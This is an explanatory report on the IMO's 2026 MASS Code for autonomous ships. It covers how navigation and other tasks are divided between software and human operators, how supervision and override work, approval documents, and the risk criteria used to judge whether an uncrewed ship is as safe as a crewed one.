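# Assuring tasks delegated to software on autonomous ships: how work and responsibility are divided between people and machines

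## Autonomous ships and the rules they operate under

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for merchant shipping, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction. The definition comes from its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a voluntary code that took effect on 1 July 2026. Because of the phrase "to a varying degree", the definition covers very different vessels, such as a fully crewed cargo ship on which software keeps the night lookout and a ship with nobody on board that software steers while a person ashore supervises.

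In its announcement of the Code, IMO (2026) described the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited but noted that successful trials are multiplying. Japan, for example, has run trials with four vessels and two shore control centres, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, describes the industry's shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported operation. He is a vice-president of ABS, which has a commercial interest in approving such ships, but his account fits the Code, whose stated objectives include human oversight.

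### What the software does, and what people do from ashore

An autonomous navigation system can, under specified conditions, navigate a ship without human intervention. It starts with a voyage plan, which it either receives or draws up from charts and other nautical data. The master (the ship's captain) should approve the plan before the system can use it. At sea, the system collects data on the ship's surroundings, interprets it and predicts how the situation will develop. When another vessel or shallow water presents a risk, the system should change course or speed in line with COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, without creating a new danger for others. It also keeps the ship on the planned route within set limits and alerts the master when the ship needs to leave it.

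An owner may hand any one of these jobs to software and leave the others with people. Anyone who can control navigation should also be able to override the system immediately, by means that do not depend on it.

In remote operation, a person still does the work, but from outside the ship. That person works in a remote operations centre (ROC), from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. One centre may serve several ships. The Code covers even a ship steered from an office, which has little independence of human interaction, so the category is wider than its definition.

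Under the preamble to the Code, an automated ship is a MASS only if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that onboard crew would otherwise perform. This test is loose, since an ordinary autopilot also replaces a helmsman. In practice, the government of the country where the ship is registered decides, because the Code applies only where that government deems compliance with the other rules impracticable or insufficient. Two sister ships with identical equipment could therefore be classified differently if they are registered in different countries.

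### Why the older rules are not enough

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) of 1974. The IMO acknowledges in the Code's preamble that the existing SOLAS rules are based on every ship having at least a minimum crew on board to carry out the tasks needed for safe operation. The preamble also mentions accepted norms about manual intervention on board, which will need adjusting as software and remote operators take over key functions.

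Manual intervention is the most important safeguard for delegated tasks, meaning tasks that software now performs instead of crew. If heavy rain on a radar screen looks like a ship, an officer on the bridge can look out of the window, see that it is a squall, and carry on. If a cooling pump begins to fail without setting off an alarm, an engineer on his rounds can hear the change in its sound and repair it. In both cases, a person nearby corrects what the equipment got wrong. The rules required those people to be on board, but mainly to perform tasks. Because their presence could be taken for granted, there was little need to list their ability to notice and fix problems as a separate safeguard. If the crew are removed from the ship or moved to an office, that safeguard is lost, but the loss doesn't appear on any drawing or equipment list.

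Much of the Code can be read as an attempt to write that safeguard down. An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still working in the conditions it was designed for, which is roughly what the officer did when he stopped trusting the radar. If the navigation system fails, there should be other ways to operate the ship safely. Qualified people, on board or ashore, should be available to find the cause of a fault and correct it. This may be harder from ashore, because a remote operator cannot hear the pump unless the ship has a sensor that picks up the sound and a link that carries it.

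Governments have little experience with operations centres for autonomous ships. The Code lets a flag state treat such a centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the existing watchkeeping rules may also apply to the people in it. IMO's report of the session that adopted the Code records one delegation's objection that there was too little experience with these centres to decide the point, but the provision was kept.

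### The parties

The flag state, the country where a ship is registered, decides whether the Code applies to the ship, approves the design and certifies the result. The Code calls the flag state's authority "the Administration". An earlier draft defined this term as the government of the state whose flag the ship is entitled to fly, and IACS, the association of classification societies, supported that wording in *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024). The adopted text omits the definition and relies on SOLAS for terms it does not define.

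A flag state may rely for much of this work on a classification society, an organisation that sets technical rules for ships and often surveys them on a government's behalf. A society that the flag state has recognised for the purpose may issue the ship's safety certificate and the separate certificate that an operations centre needs for each MASS it operates.

The shipping company runs the vessel and keeps its safety management system, the procedures that ship and shore staff follow. For a MASS, the company should extend those procedures to the operations centre and document what the company, the centre and the ship each do. Another firm may run the centre under its own safety management system if the flag state is satisfied with the arrangement.

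Remote operators, the people who work in the centre, should hold qualifications at least as high as those required by the 1978 convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (STCW), and have further training in remote operation. A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, even when the master is ashore.

The equipment maker's role is less clearly defined. The Code defines the "submitter", the entity that seeks approval and deals with the flag state, but not the manufacturer. The chapter on software covers makers, since under it entities that develop, deploy or operate software should have mechanisms to ensure accountability, and auditors should be able to trace the software to them. These provisions are limited, given that the maker usually knows most about how the system behaves, and they leave much to contracts between the maker, the submitter and the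 company.

### The vocabulary of proof

Assurance means giving people good grounds for confidence that a system will do what its makers claim. It needs evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. This report uses the usual engineering definition because the Code calls for "testing and assurance" of software throughout its life but never defines "assurance".

Verification is formally defined as testing and evaluation to prove that the ship and its systems meet their technical requirements at a particular stage of development. Validation is defined as testing and evaluation to prove that they are effective, dependable and safe in real operation, in adverse and abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a trial can verify that a camera detects a ten-metre boat at two nautical miles in daylight, as its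 specification requires, but the same camera would be unfit for a route that crosses a bay full of kayaks at dusk. Both definitions use the word "prove", which is too strong because trials only sample the conditions a ship may meet.

The reference point for all this evidence is the concept of operations, or ConOps. It is the base document for approval, and describes:

- the ship, its autonomous or remotely operated functions and their uses;
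- the limits within which the ship may operate, and what happens when it leaves them;
- any operations centre;
- the people involved and the tasks that remain with them;
- the rules that apply, with any deviations and the reasons for them.

These contents include the operational envelope, which sets out the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship. It covers conditions such as sea area, traffic density, wind, visibility and radio coverage, and how tasks are divided between people and software in each mode of operation. The operational design domain (ODD) is narrower, covering the range of conditions in which one system works as intended. The ship's envelope includes the ODDs of all relevant systems.

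Suppose a ship detects other vessels with a camera and a radar, and fog blinds the camera. The camera is now outside its ODD, but the ship may still be inside its operational envelope, because the radar works in fog and the ConOps allows the ship to proceed on radar at reduced speed. Under the Code, this is a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance, such as holding position clear of the traffic. If it cannot do that either, contingency plans apply. A system that operates outside the envelope without reaching a fallback state may be in what the Code calls an unsafe state, which could lead directly to an accident if nobody corrects it.

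Whether the ship in the fog is inside its envelope depends on the ConOps as well as the weather. If the ConOps had set a minimum visibility of two miles, the same fog would have put the ship outside its envelope even with the radar working perfectly. The submitter proposes that limit and the flag state accepts it, so much of assurance consists of checking that the limit is set correctly. The Code's wording is sometimes confusing. Its chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which is much closer to what the Code calls a degraded state elsewhere.

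### Scope, legal status and timetable

The Code applies to cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS and to any operations centres that serve them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the size threshold as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. The IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries or other ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service.

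The Code applies function by function within a ship, even with people on board. A bulk carrier with twenty crew and an autonomous lookout should meet the provisions on lookout, while its engine room stays under the ordinary rules if the crew run it in the usual way.

The Code is a recommendation. Its provisions use "should" throughout, and a flag state may follow a different approval process. SOLAS and COLREG still bind the ship. If a ship uses the Code to meet a SOLAS requirement, its SOLAS certificate should record the exemption or equivalent arrangement. The resolution that adopted the Code urges governments to facilitate the operation of ships that comply with it, but allows them to take additional safety measures within their own jurisdictions. A flag state's certificate therefore does not guarantee entry to another country's waters.

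The work behind the Code began in 2018, when three IMO committees started examining how existing rules would apply to autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. The Maritime Safety Committee finished its part at its 103rd session, and a later committee paper, IMO (2022), records its decision that any change to the rules would need a justification and a new proposal. By its 109th session, the committee had a draft code and a revised road map, which MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code* describes. The road map scheduled the voluntary version for adoption in May 2026, and the committee adopted it on schedule at its 111th session, held from 13 to 22 May.

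Next, governments and industry are to report how the Code works in use during an experience-building phase. The committee has agreed to hold this phase, but the working group ran out of time in May before it could discuss a framework. The framework, a reporting template and the specifications for a shared data repository were left to the 112th session. That session has not yet met; the invitation, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), sets it for 14 to 18 December 2026. Until governments agree on what to report, each flag state will choose how to record experience with the first ships. Shipping Australia's *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code* compares the phase to a stress test and calls the Code's real-world performance untested, which is fair because the text is only months old.

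Development of a mandatory code is due to begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's report, several delegations in May called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, and the working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious. The group kept 2030 as the target for adoption, on the understanding that it may need to be reconsidered.

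## How tasks are divided between people and software

The Code applies to a ship function by function, so applicants for approval need a way to record who or what does each job. Its definitions chapter provides the terms, most of which cover both people and software.

IMO defines an agent as a human or a piece of software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. "Responsible" here means that designers have given the agent the job, and has no bearing on legal liability. A control action is any one of four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying the decision out. Software that only monitors the radar therefore performs control actions, even if a person always steers.

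A task is a set of actions that enables the ship's functions and operations. A function is a task or group of tasks, with the associated duties and responsibilities, that the ship needs to operate. For example, avoiding collisions is a function, and working out whether a ferry will pass clear is one task within it. Designers have some freedom in how they group tasks into functions. The Code's navigation chapter separates situational awareness from collision avoidance, but radar detection could go under either because a ship must be detected before it can be avoided.

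To override is to take over control of functions or systems that are under autonomous or remote operation. The definition covers both an engineer on board who takes back control of a pump from an operator ashore and a person who takes the helm from software.

The Code does not define supervision, although its definition of an agent depends on the word. *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), a study by the classification society DNV GL for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), defines supervising as checking that a system is operational, that it performs its function as intended, or both. An operator who checks only that the system is operational can watch a summary of its condition and rely on alarms. Checking how it performs its function takes far more attention, because the operator must follow each step closely enough to validate it, for example by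 comparing every course change with the radar picture. An entry that reads only "supervised by remote operator" could mean either.

The supervisor does not have to be a person. For instance, the Code's chapter on stability allows either a human operator or an independent supervising function to oversee the system that assesses the ship's stability.

### Five questions about each function

Under the Code, the ConOps describes the ship's modes of operation, meaning the conditions under which its functions run: autonomously or remotely, with or without people on board. The mode may change from one phase of a voyage to the next, and the ConOps should give the criteria and procedures for changing it. IMO expects the description of the modes to identify:

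- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
- which agents, human or software, perform them;
- how the functions are supervised, and by which agents;
- where each agent is, on board or remote;
- which other systems and people take part in performing the control action.

The tasks given to software and the location of its supervisor can vary independently. Suppose the same software plans and executes every course change on two ships. An officer on the bridge supervises it on the first ship, while an operator ashore supervises it through a satellite link on the second. Only the second ship needs an operations centre and a plan for losing the link.

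The question about other systems and people covers contributors who are easy to forget. EMSA calls their role "support", as distinct from performing or supervising. In one of its examples, a navigation system calculates a ship's arrival time, but a remote operator first has to load the port's traffic regulations into it. If the operator loads last year's rules, the result will be wrong.

The Code also limits how tasks can be divided. It states that operating a ship without human interaction has limitations, and concludes that the crew and remote operators managing it should always be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions. A designer may assign software to both perform and supervise a function, but a qualified person still has to be ready to replace it.

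### Labels for whole ships

Giving a ship a single grade is quicker than describing how each task is divided. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) summarises the four degrees of autonomy that IMO used when it reviewed its existing rules. At Degree One, seafarers on board work with automated decision support. At Degree Two, people operate the ship remotely with seafarers on board, and at Degree Three they do so with nobody on board. At Degree Four, the ship's own systems determine its actions without human direction.

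The adopted Code goes function by function and does not define degrees or levels of autonomy. Its definitions chapter lists none, and its certificate forms have no box for one. Morgan, however, writes that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy", and another article by gCaptain, which published his, reports that the framework defines four levels. The confusion may go back to the end of the earlier review, when IMO foresaw a code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". Kasimatis, in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the classification society DNV (formerly DNV GL), expects autonomy itself to arrive function by function as well.

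Of the four degrees, One to Three depend largely on where people are, while Four depends on who makes the decisions. A crewed ship whose software chooses and executes avoidance manoeuvres by itself could therefore fit Degree One, because it has a crew aboard, or Degree Four, because the software decides.

Classification societies have produced finer schemes. EMSA compared guidelines that four of them published between 2017 and 2020. ClassNK's approach is to break tasks into sub-tasks and divide these between people and systems. The other three societies use scales:

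| Society | Scale | Unit | Location of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV GL (2018) | Five levels, from manual to autonomous | A function | Described separately, without fixed categories |
| Bureau Veritas (2019) | Five degrees, A0 to A4 | An automation system | Mainly on a separate scale for direct and remote control |
| Lloyd's Register (2017) | Seven levels, AL0 to AL6 | A system, which may contain parts at lower levels | Included in the levels |

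The scales differ even on full autonomy. At DNV GL's highest level, the system performs the function and a human normally cannot intervene, whereas at Bureau Veritas's highest level a human can always take control. A function at DNV GL's highest level would be hard to reconcile with the Code, under which crew and remote operators should be able to intervene. The societies may have revised these editions since, but an owner who only calls a system "fully autonomous" still hasn't specified whether a human can override it.

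Researchers disagree about whether levels of automation are worth keeping. EMSA cites Jamieson and Skraaning, who argued in 2017 that levels ignore the complexity of real operating environments and therefore produce unreliable predictions. In the same year, Endsley defended levels as a way to explain design choices to stakeholders and to study how automation affects an operator's awareness of the situation. Both arguments can be true, because a level is a convenient summary for an owner choosing between concepts, but a flag state approving a particular ship needs the details. EMSA drew on the research about levels but did not adopt a scale of its own.

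### A system that changes level at the press of a button

The Artificial Chief Engineer, a Rolls-Royce control system concept, shows how little a single label can convey. Mansor explains in *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* that the system manages a naval ship's power and propulsion, including choosing which engines and generators to run. Rolls-Royce tried it on a simulated 8,000-tonne destroyer with one gas turbine, four diesel generators and two electric propulsion motors.

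The system has three decision modes. It can change the machinery configuration on its own and inform the crew afterwards. It can announce its decision and wait for a set period, during which an operator may veto it. Or it can wait for an operator's approval before making any change. The software gathers and analyses the same kinds of data in every mode, and the modes differ only in how a decision leads to action. A crew may be on board in any of them. Mansor notes that different parts of one vessel may also have different levels of autonomy, so a single level for the whole ship would have to average over its systems as well as over time.

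Labels work no better for teams. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, imagine a warship team in which a leader directs several operators. Each operator controls one subtask with some automated help. Designers then automate two of the jobs and assign one person to monitor both. The rest of the team works as before, but that person now monitors machines that are in control, which was nobody's job before. Frizell and Weir add that designers may create such a role without noticing, because they think they have automated a whole task when they have automated only part of it.

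### From the Fitts list to the four control actions

Engineers call the division of work between people and machines function allocation. The best-known early guide is a list that Fitts published in 1951, which Frizell and Weir reproduce. According to the list, people are better at:

- detecting faint sights and sounds, and perceiving patterns in them;
- improvising;
- storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts;
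- reasoning inductively and exercising judgment.

Machines are better at:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly;
- repetitive work;
- storing information briefly and then erasing it;
- reasoning deductively, including calculation;
- doing many things at once.

Designers who follow the list compare its two columns and give each task to whichever side does it better. Frizell and Weir find the list remarkably relevant today, but some entries are less so now that software can recognise vessels in camera images and store far more than any person remembers. More usefully, they observe that people are poor at monitoring repetitive processes for long periods. A designer who gives software everything it does well will often leave people with this kind of monitoring.

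The list also treats each task as a single unit. In a 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four system functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. They derived these from the stages in which people process information. People, software or both can carry out each function. EMSA bases its own framework on this paper.

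Under EMSA's definitions of the stages, acquisition means sensing and registering data, such as radar echoes, and may include sorting them by priority. Analysis can mean checking a value against a threshold, following a trend or making a prediction, such as how close a tanker will pass in ten minutes. A decision requires comparing options and choosing one, often when goals conflict, such as staying clear of the tanker and staying in deep water. Implementation means moving the rudder or changing the engine speed.

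The Code's four control actions match these stages almost word for word. The Code gives no source for them, but its chapter on risk assessment refers to RBAT, the tool that EMSA developed from this framework, so a connection is likely.

EMSA cautions that the stages depend on one another and sometimes repeat. For example, an officer who is unsure about a radar echo looks at the radar again before deciding. A table that assigns one agent to each stage is therefore a simplified picture of the work. EMSA lets designers list control actions in another order where the four-step sequence would be artificial.

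### Automation creates new work for people

Sheridan and Parasuraman argued in 2006 that automation cannot simply supplant human activity, because it changes what people do. EMSA's framework cites them in rejecting the idea that a designer can move a task between people and machines and leave everything else unchanged. Comparing people and machines task by task suggests that this is possible.

Mansor reports that in a trial of the Artificial Chief Engineer, serving and former Royal Navy personnel found the display clear and useful when the software acted by itself. When they had to veto or approve its decisions, they found the information insufficient and hard to interpret quickly. The display was the same apart from the added buttons, but the users now had to judge the software's plan before it took effect, which is a different task from choosing the engines. The trial had too few users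 for statistical conclusions, but designers can still treat the result as a warning.

People's skills change too. Frizell and Weir argue that a system that can act alone only briefly, or in a few situations, does little to reduce an operator's workload, while one that acts alone most of the time leaves the operator out of practice when it stops. They recommend that designers of highly autonomous warships avoid, where possible, having a person monitor the automation or take over from it. Their argument relies on experience with cars and on the sudden demands of battle damage, so it may not apply in full to a cargo ship that can slow down and wait. The loss of practice still applies, because the Code expects someone on every such ship, or ashore, to be prepared to take over.

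Designers now check more than whether each agent can do each task. EMSA adopts five principles from Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014). First, each agent should be capable of each function assigned to it. Second, it should be capable of all its functions together. Third, the coordination that the division requires between agents should be feasible. Fourth, the division should suit work that changes with circumstances. Fifth, designers should choose the division deliberately, predicting its cost, performance and effects on the people involved.

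Checking all functions together is particularly useful for operations centres, because a person who can supervise one ship leaving port may be unable to supervise three, even if each ship's documents look reasonable on their own. Too little work is also a problem because bored operators lose track of what the system is doing. EMSA adds a record of who supports and who supervises each automated control action, so that the remaining human work appears next to the software's.

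A table drawn up at the design stage covers only the work that designers foresee. Operators may still invent workarounds, or stop using the automation, if it forces them into an awkward sequence of steps. Under the Code, remote operators are expected to take part in validating systems in real-case scenarios before certification, which gives them a chance to report extra work that the designers missed.

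### The task allocation summary and the MASS Record

The submitter records the division of work in a task allocation summary, which the flag state approves. The summary describes how functions and tasks are divided between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. IMO says it should focus on the expected control actions and contain enough detail to evaluate the human operators' workload and the cognitive support they receive.

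The summary is due at preliminary design approval, at final approval, and again during operation if the approved concept or the assumptions behind it change. Under the Code, those who set the minimum crew should take the summary into account. The summary also guides the additional training of any crew on board.

The approved summary accompanies the MASS Record, a form permanently attached to the ship's safety certificate. The Record describes the ConOps and contains the survey requirements, the authorised deviations from other rules and a list of the operations centres approved for the ship. One of its tables lists every function in each voyage phase, with the function's possible modes of operation, the agent that performs it, the agent that supervises it and where both agents are located.

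The Record's table has no column for individual control actions or for the other systems and people involved, so a reader who has only the table may not learn which part of a function the software performs. Those details belong in the ConOps and the task allocation summary, but the Code provides no template for the summary. Until governments agree on one, flag states could approve summaries with very different amounts of detail.

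### An invented example: a coastal ship with nobody on board

This example uses an invented 90-metre coastal cargo ship of about 3,000 gross tonnage that carries containers between two ports with nobody on board. It has an autonomous navigation system, and separate monitoring software checks that system's sensors and the ship's response to commands. The master and a remote operator work in an operations centre ashore. The Code permits this because nobody is on board; if anyone were, the master should be on board too.

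The table divides collision avoidance in normal operation.

| Voyage phase | Control action | Performer and location | Supervisor and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour departure | Acquire information | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Harbour departure | Analyse it | Remote operator, ashore | Master, ashore |
| Harbour departure | Decide | Remote operator, ashore | Master, ashore |
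| Harbour departure | Carry out the decision | Remote operator, ashore | Monitoring software, on board |
| Coastal transit | Acquire information | Navigation system, on board | Monitoring software, on board |
| Coastal transit | Analyse it | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Coastal transit | Decide | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Coastal transit | Carry out the decision | Navigation system, on board | Monitoring software, on board |
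| Arrival | Acquire information | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Arrival | Analyse it | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Arrival | Decide | Remote operator, ashore | Master, ashore |
| Arrival | Carry out the decision | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, ashore |

The remote operator steers the ship out of the harbour, using the radar and camera pictures that the navigation system sends ashore. The monitoring software checks that the ship receives and carries out the operator's commands. In coastal transit, the navigation system avoids other vessels by itself while the operator monitors its course changes and can override them. On arrival, the system proposes each manoeuvre and waits for the operator to approve it.

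Existing labels fit this ship badly. On the Bureau Veritas scale, as EMSA describes it, coastal transit resembles A3, where the system acts under supervision without requesting confirmation, and arrival resembles A2, where it requests confirmation. Harbour departure is closest to A0 because the system only gathers information, but A0 assumes that the people in control are on board. The Code's own categories are also coarse. Departure counts as remotely operated and transit as autonomous, but on arrival the software analyses the traffic and a person decides, so the submitter would have to explain that mode in words.

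The table omits several contributors. The ship depends on a communication link, on staff ashore who load chart updates, and on the harbour's vessel traffic service, which warns the operator about other ships. The operator may also supervise other ships. IMO gives a similar example in the Code. If an operations centre is approved to control one ship, adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval.

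The table also covers only normal operation, whereas a task allocation summary has to cover failures and poor conditions too. If the link fails during harbour departure, the remote operator, who normally performs three of the four control actions in that phase, can no longer perform any of them. The navigation system has to analyse the traffic, decide what to do and take the ship to a fallback state, such as holding position clear of the channel. Its makers therefore have to design and test it to make decisions in the harbour that the table doesn't assign to it. Decisions move to the operator instead if fog obscures the cameras' view in coastal transit and the ConOps then requires the operator to approve every manoeuvre. An operator who was supervising three quiet ships now has to make decisions for one of them, and someone else may have to take over the other two.

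## How much risk is acceptable, and who has to accept it

A task allocation summary shows the flag state who does what on a ship, but not whether that arrangement is safe enough. IMO's test is that an autonomous ship should reach the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". This test appears in the Code's preamble, its objectives and its chapters on approval and risk assessment.

### The conventional ship as a benchmark

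The comparison is attractive because governments already accept the risk of ordinary shipping, so nobody has to justify a tolerable number of deaths. It also doesn't require developers to achieve perfection. But the Code's definitions chapter doesn't define a conventional ship or explain how to measure its safety. It defines intolerable risk as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which an assessor can't use in a calculation. The submitter and the flag state should instead agree on evaluation criteria for each ship. It is also unclear whether "expected" refers to what conventional ships achieve or to what the rules require of them. The second is stricter because crews do not always follow the rules.

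The choice of ships for comparison makes a large difference. According to ELSTAT, the Greek statistical authority, 8 of the 1,848 Greek merchant ships of 100 gross register tons and over had an accident in 2025, a rate of 0.43%. Those eight ships averaged about 2,100 tons, against about 18,800 for the whole fleet. Eight accidents are too few to prove that small ships are more dangerous, but the invented coastal ship from the previous section, at 3,000 gross tonnage, would be easier or harder to approve depending on whether the flag state compares it with all ships or with ships of its own size.

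The kind of accident matters even more. British investigators logged 880 occurrences involving merchant vessels in 2025, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents*. Of these, 596 were marine incidents, 249 were less serious casualties, 30 were serious and 5 were very serious, meaning they involved loss of life, loss of the vessel or major environmental damage. A rate based on all 880 is 176 times as high as one based on the five. Minor occurrences give an assessor more data, but an autonomous ship could be better than a human crew at avoiding minor scrapes against a quay and much worse at surviving a fire. Counts of minor occurrences also depend on reporting, so a ship that logs every close approach automatically may look worse than a crewed ship whose officers report only some of theirs.

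Comparisons of risk also depend on the unit of exposure. Suppose the coastal ship makes 300 passages a year and an ocean-going ship makes 15. If both have the same accident rate per year, the coastal ship's rate per passage is one-twentieth of the other's. For collision avoidance, a rate per encounter with another vessel would be fairer than either, but national accident statistics rarely count encounters that end without an accident.

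The hardest choice is whether to accept a new kind of accident in exchange for fewer of the old ones. For example, a conventional ship might have ten crew, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying on board each year, or 0.001 expected deaths a year in total. It might also cause 0.0002 expected deaths a year on other vessels, mostly fishing boats. An unmanned replacement that caused 0.0006 expected deaths a year on other vessels would halve total expected deaths, from 0.0012 to 0.0006, but triple the risk to people on those vessels. It would pass a test based on total deaths but fail one that requires that nobody outside the ship be worse off.

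The Code gives some support for protecting the fishermen but doesn't settle the question. One of its objectives is for all ships to coexist safely without negatively affecting each other, and a ship in a fallback state should avoid harming other ships. However, the main provision on risk assessment lists risks to persons on board, the environment and the safety of the MASS itself. It omits people on other vessels, who are the most likely to be hurt when the MASS is unmanned. A flag state can address this omission by agreeing on separate risk criteria for each group instead of a single total.

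### Formal Safety Assessment and ALARP

Shipping already has a procedure for weighing risk against cost, called Formal Safety Assessment (FSA). It has five steps: identify the hazards, analyse the risks, propose ways to control them, compare costs with benefits, and recommend what to do. According to IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment*, FSA was partly a response to the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when an offshore platform in the North Sea exploded and 167 people died. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom introduced the concept at IMO in 1993, and that IMO's committees approved the first guidelines in 2002 and have revised them several times since.

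FSA is for making rules. It could help IMO decide whether every autonomous ship should carry a second camera system, but not whether to approve a particular ship. Enough people misunderstood this that Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed a new paragraph to dispel the idea that FSA is a risk assessment tool or technique. A flag state can still borrow FSA's risk criteria.

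Those criteria follow a principle from British safety law, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under this principle, a risk above an upper limit is intolerable whatever the benefits, and a risk below a lower limit is negligible. A risk between the two limits is tolerable only if the people who create it have reduced it until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. FSA studies have commonly set the upper limit for a crew member at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, and for passengers and people ashore at 1 in 10,000. The lower limit for all of them is 1 in a million. To judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost, many studies have used about US$3 million per death averted.

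The limit for crew is lenient. On a ship with a crew of twenty, all exposed to exactly that limit, one would die every fifty years on average. The limit cannot be applied to an unmanned ship because it has no crew, and the remaining risk falls on the crews of other vessels, people ashore and the environment.

Rajabally and Wylie, of the engineering consultancy BMT, compare the two approaches in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*. They describe equivalence to the human as the widely adopted threshold for autonomous systems. They find it less familiar to engineers than ALARP, more ambiguous and harder to support with evidence, but also less demanding. Suppose a cheap thermal camera would halve the chance of missing an unlit boat at night. If the software already matches an average lookout, the equivalence test doesn't require the camera, but ALARP does unless the camera's cost is out of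 proportion to the benefit. ALARP can also be more lenient, since it allows a greater risk than a conventional ship's if the risk is below the upper limit and too expensive to reduce.

The Code includes elements of both tests. Besides meeting the conventional-ship test, designers should eliminate hazards wherever possible through inherently safe design and mitigate the rest as needed, with more independent layers of protection where the risk is greater. The Code sets no rule for when designers can stop reducing risk. An owner could reasonably prepare for both tests by showing that the ship is no worse than a comparable crewed one and explaining why each remaining improvement was not worth making.

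Either test is easier to apply if someone can estimate how often things go wrong. Rajabally and Wylie point out that software failure rates are much harder to quantify than hardware failure rates, if they can be quantified at all. For this reason, the EMSA tool that the Code refers to grades how effective the safeguards are instead of how likely the failure is. A 2019 Bureau Veritas guideline, which they also review, scores frequency and severity but leaves the flag state to decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

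### Does removing the crew remove human error?

Much of the case for autonomous ships rests on the statistic that human error causes about 80% of accidents at sea. The argument is that a ship without people should therefore avoid most accidents. Some of the literature traces the figure to a British research board in 1976.

Wróbel (2021) disputes the statistic in *Searching for the origins of the myth*. Current data also give reasons to be careful with it. EMSA's figures for 2015 to 2024, summarised in IIMS's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025 report published by EMSA*, link 64.5% of accident events to human action and 50.5% of contributing factors to human behaviour. The share rises to 78.8% only for investigated casualties that involved either human action or human behaviour. A casualty with a corroded pipe, a misleading alarm and a tired officer counts towards the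 78.8%, but replacing the officer would not fix the pipe or the alarm. Rajabally and Wylie quote a similar figure, 81.1%, from an earlier edition of the overview, but as a share of contributing factors rather than casualties.

Some of the people in these statistics were not on the ship. Sánchez Beaskoetxea Gómez, Basterrechea Iribar and colleagues (2021), in *Human error in marine accidents*, examined reports published by the US National Transportation Safety Board between 1975 and 2017 to separate the crew's part in accidents from that of pilots, companies and others. A summary by their university, UPV/EHU, lists shore and port staff, inspectors and company personnel among those whose mistakes contributed to accidents. An autonomous ship still depends on all these people, and also on programmers and remote operators.

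Accident statistics also omit the accidents that crews prevent, so even if the 80% figure were exact, it would measure only the harm that people do. For example, when an officer notices and corrects a wrong position on the chart, no investigator writes a report.

Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, examined investigation reports on 100 accidents involving 119 vessels, mostly cargo ships. For each accident, they asked whether it would have been more or less likely if the ship had been unmanned, and whether the consequences would have been better or worse if it had still happened. They left out most accidents in harbours because they assumed that people would still handle the ship there. To answer the first question, they sorted each accident's causes into 21 categories and judged how the absence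 of a crew would affect each category.

| Accident type | Cases | Less likely if unmanned | More likely | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 |

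Nearly all of the benefit comes from groundings and collisions, where officers were distracted, followed a bad passage plan or kept a poor lookout. Of the other 48 accidents, 7 would be less likely and 12 more likely.

The answers to the second question were worse for unmanned ships. In 16 of the 24 fires and 6 of the 9 floodings, the damage would have been greater without a crew. When the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* caught fire in 2010, the crew and outside help took 24 hours to control it. They rigged hoses to places that the fixed system did not reach, and later opened containers to put out smaller fires inside. Wróbel and colleagues judged this nearly impossible by remote control. However, the 100 accidents killed 63 people, including rescuers, and an unmanned ship would have no crew at risk.

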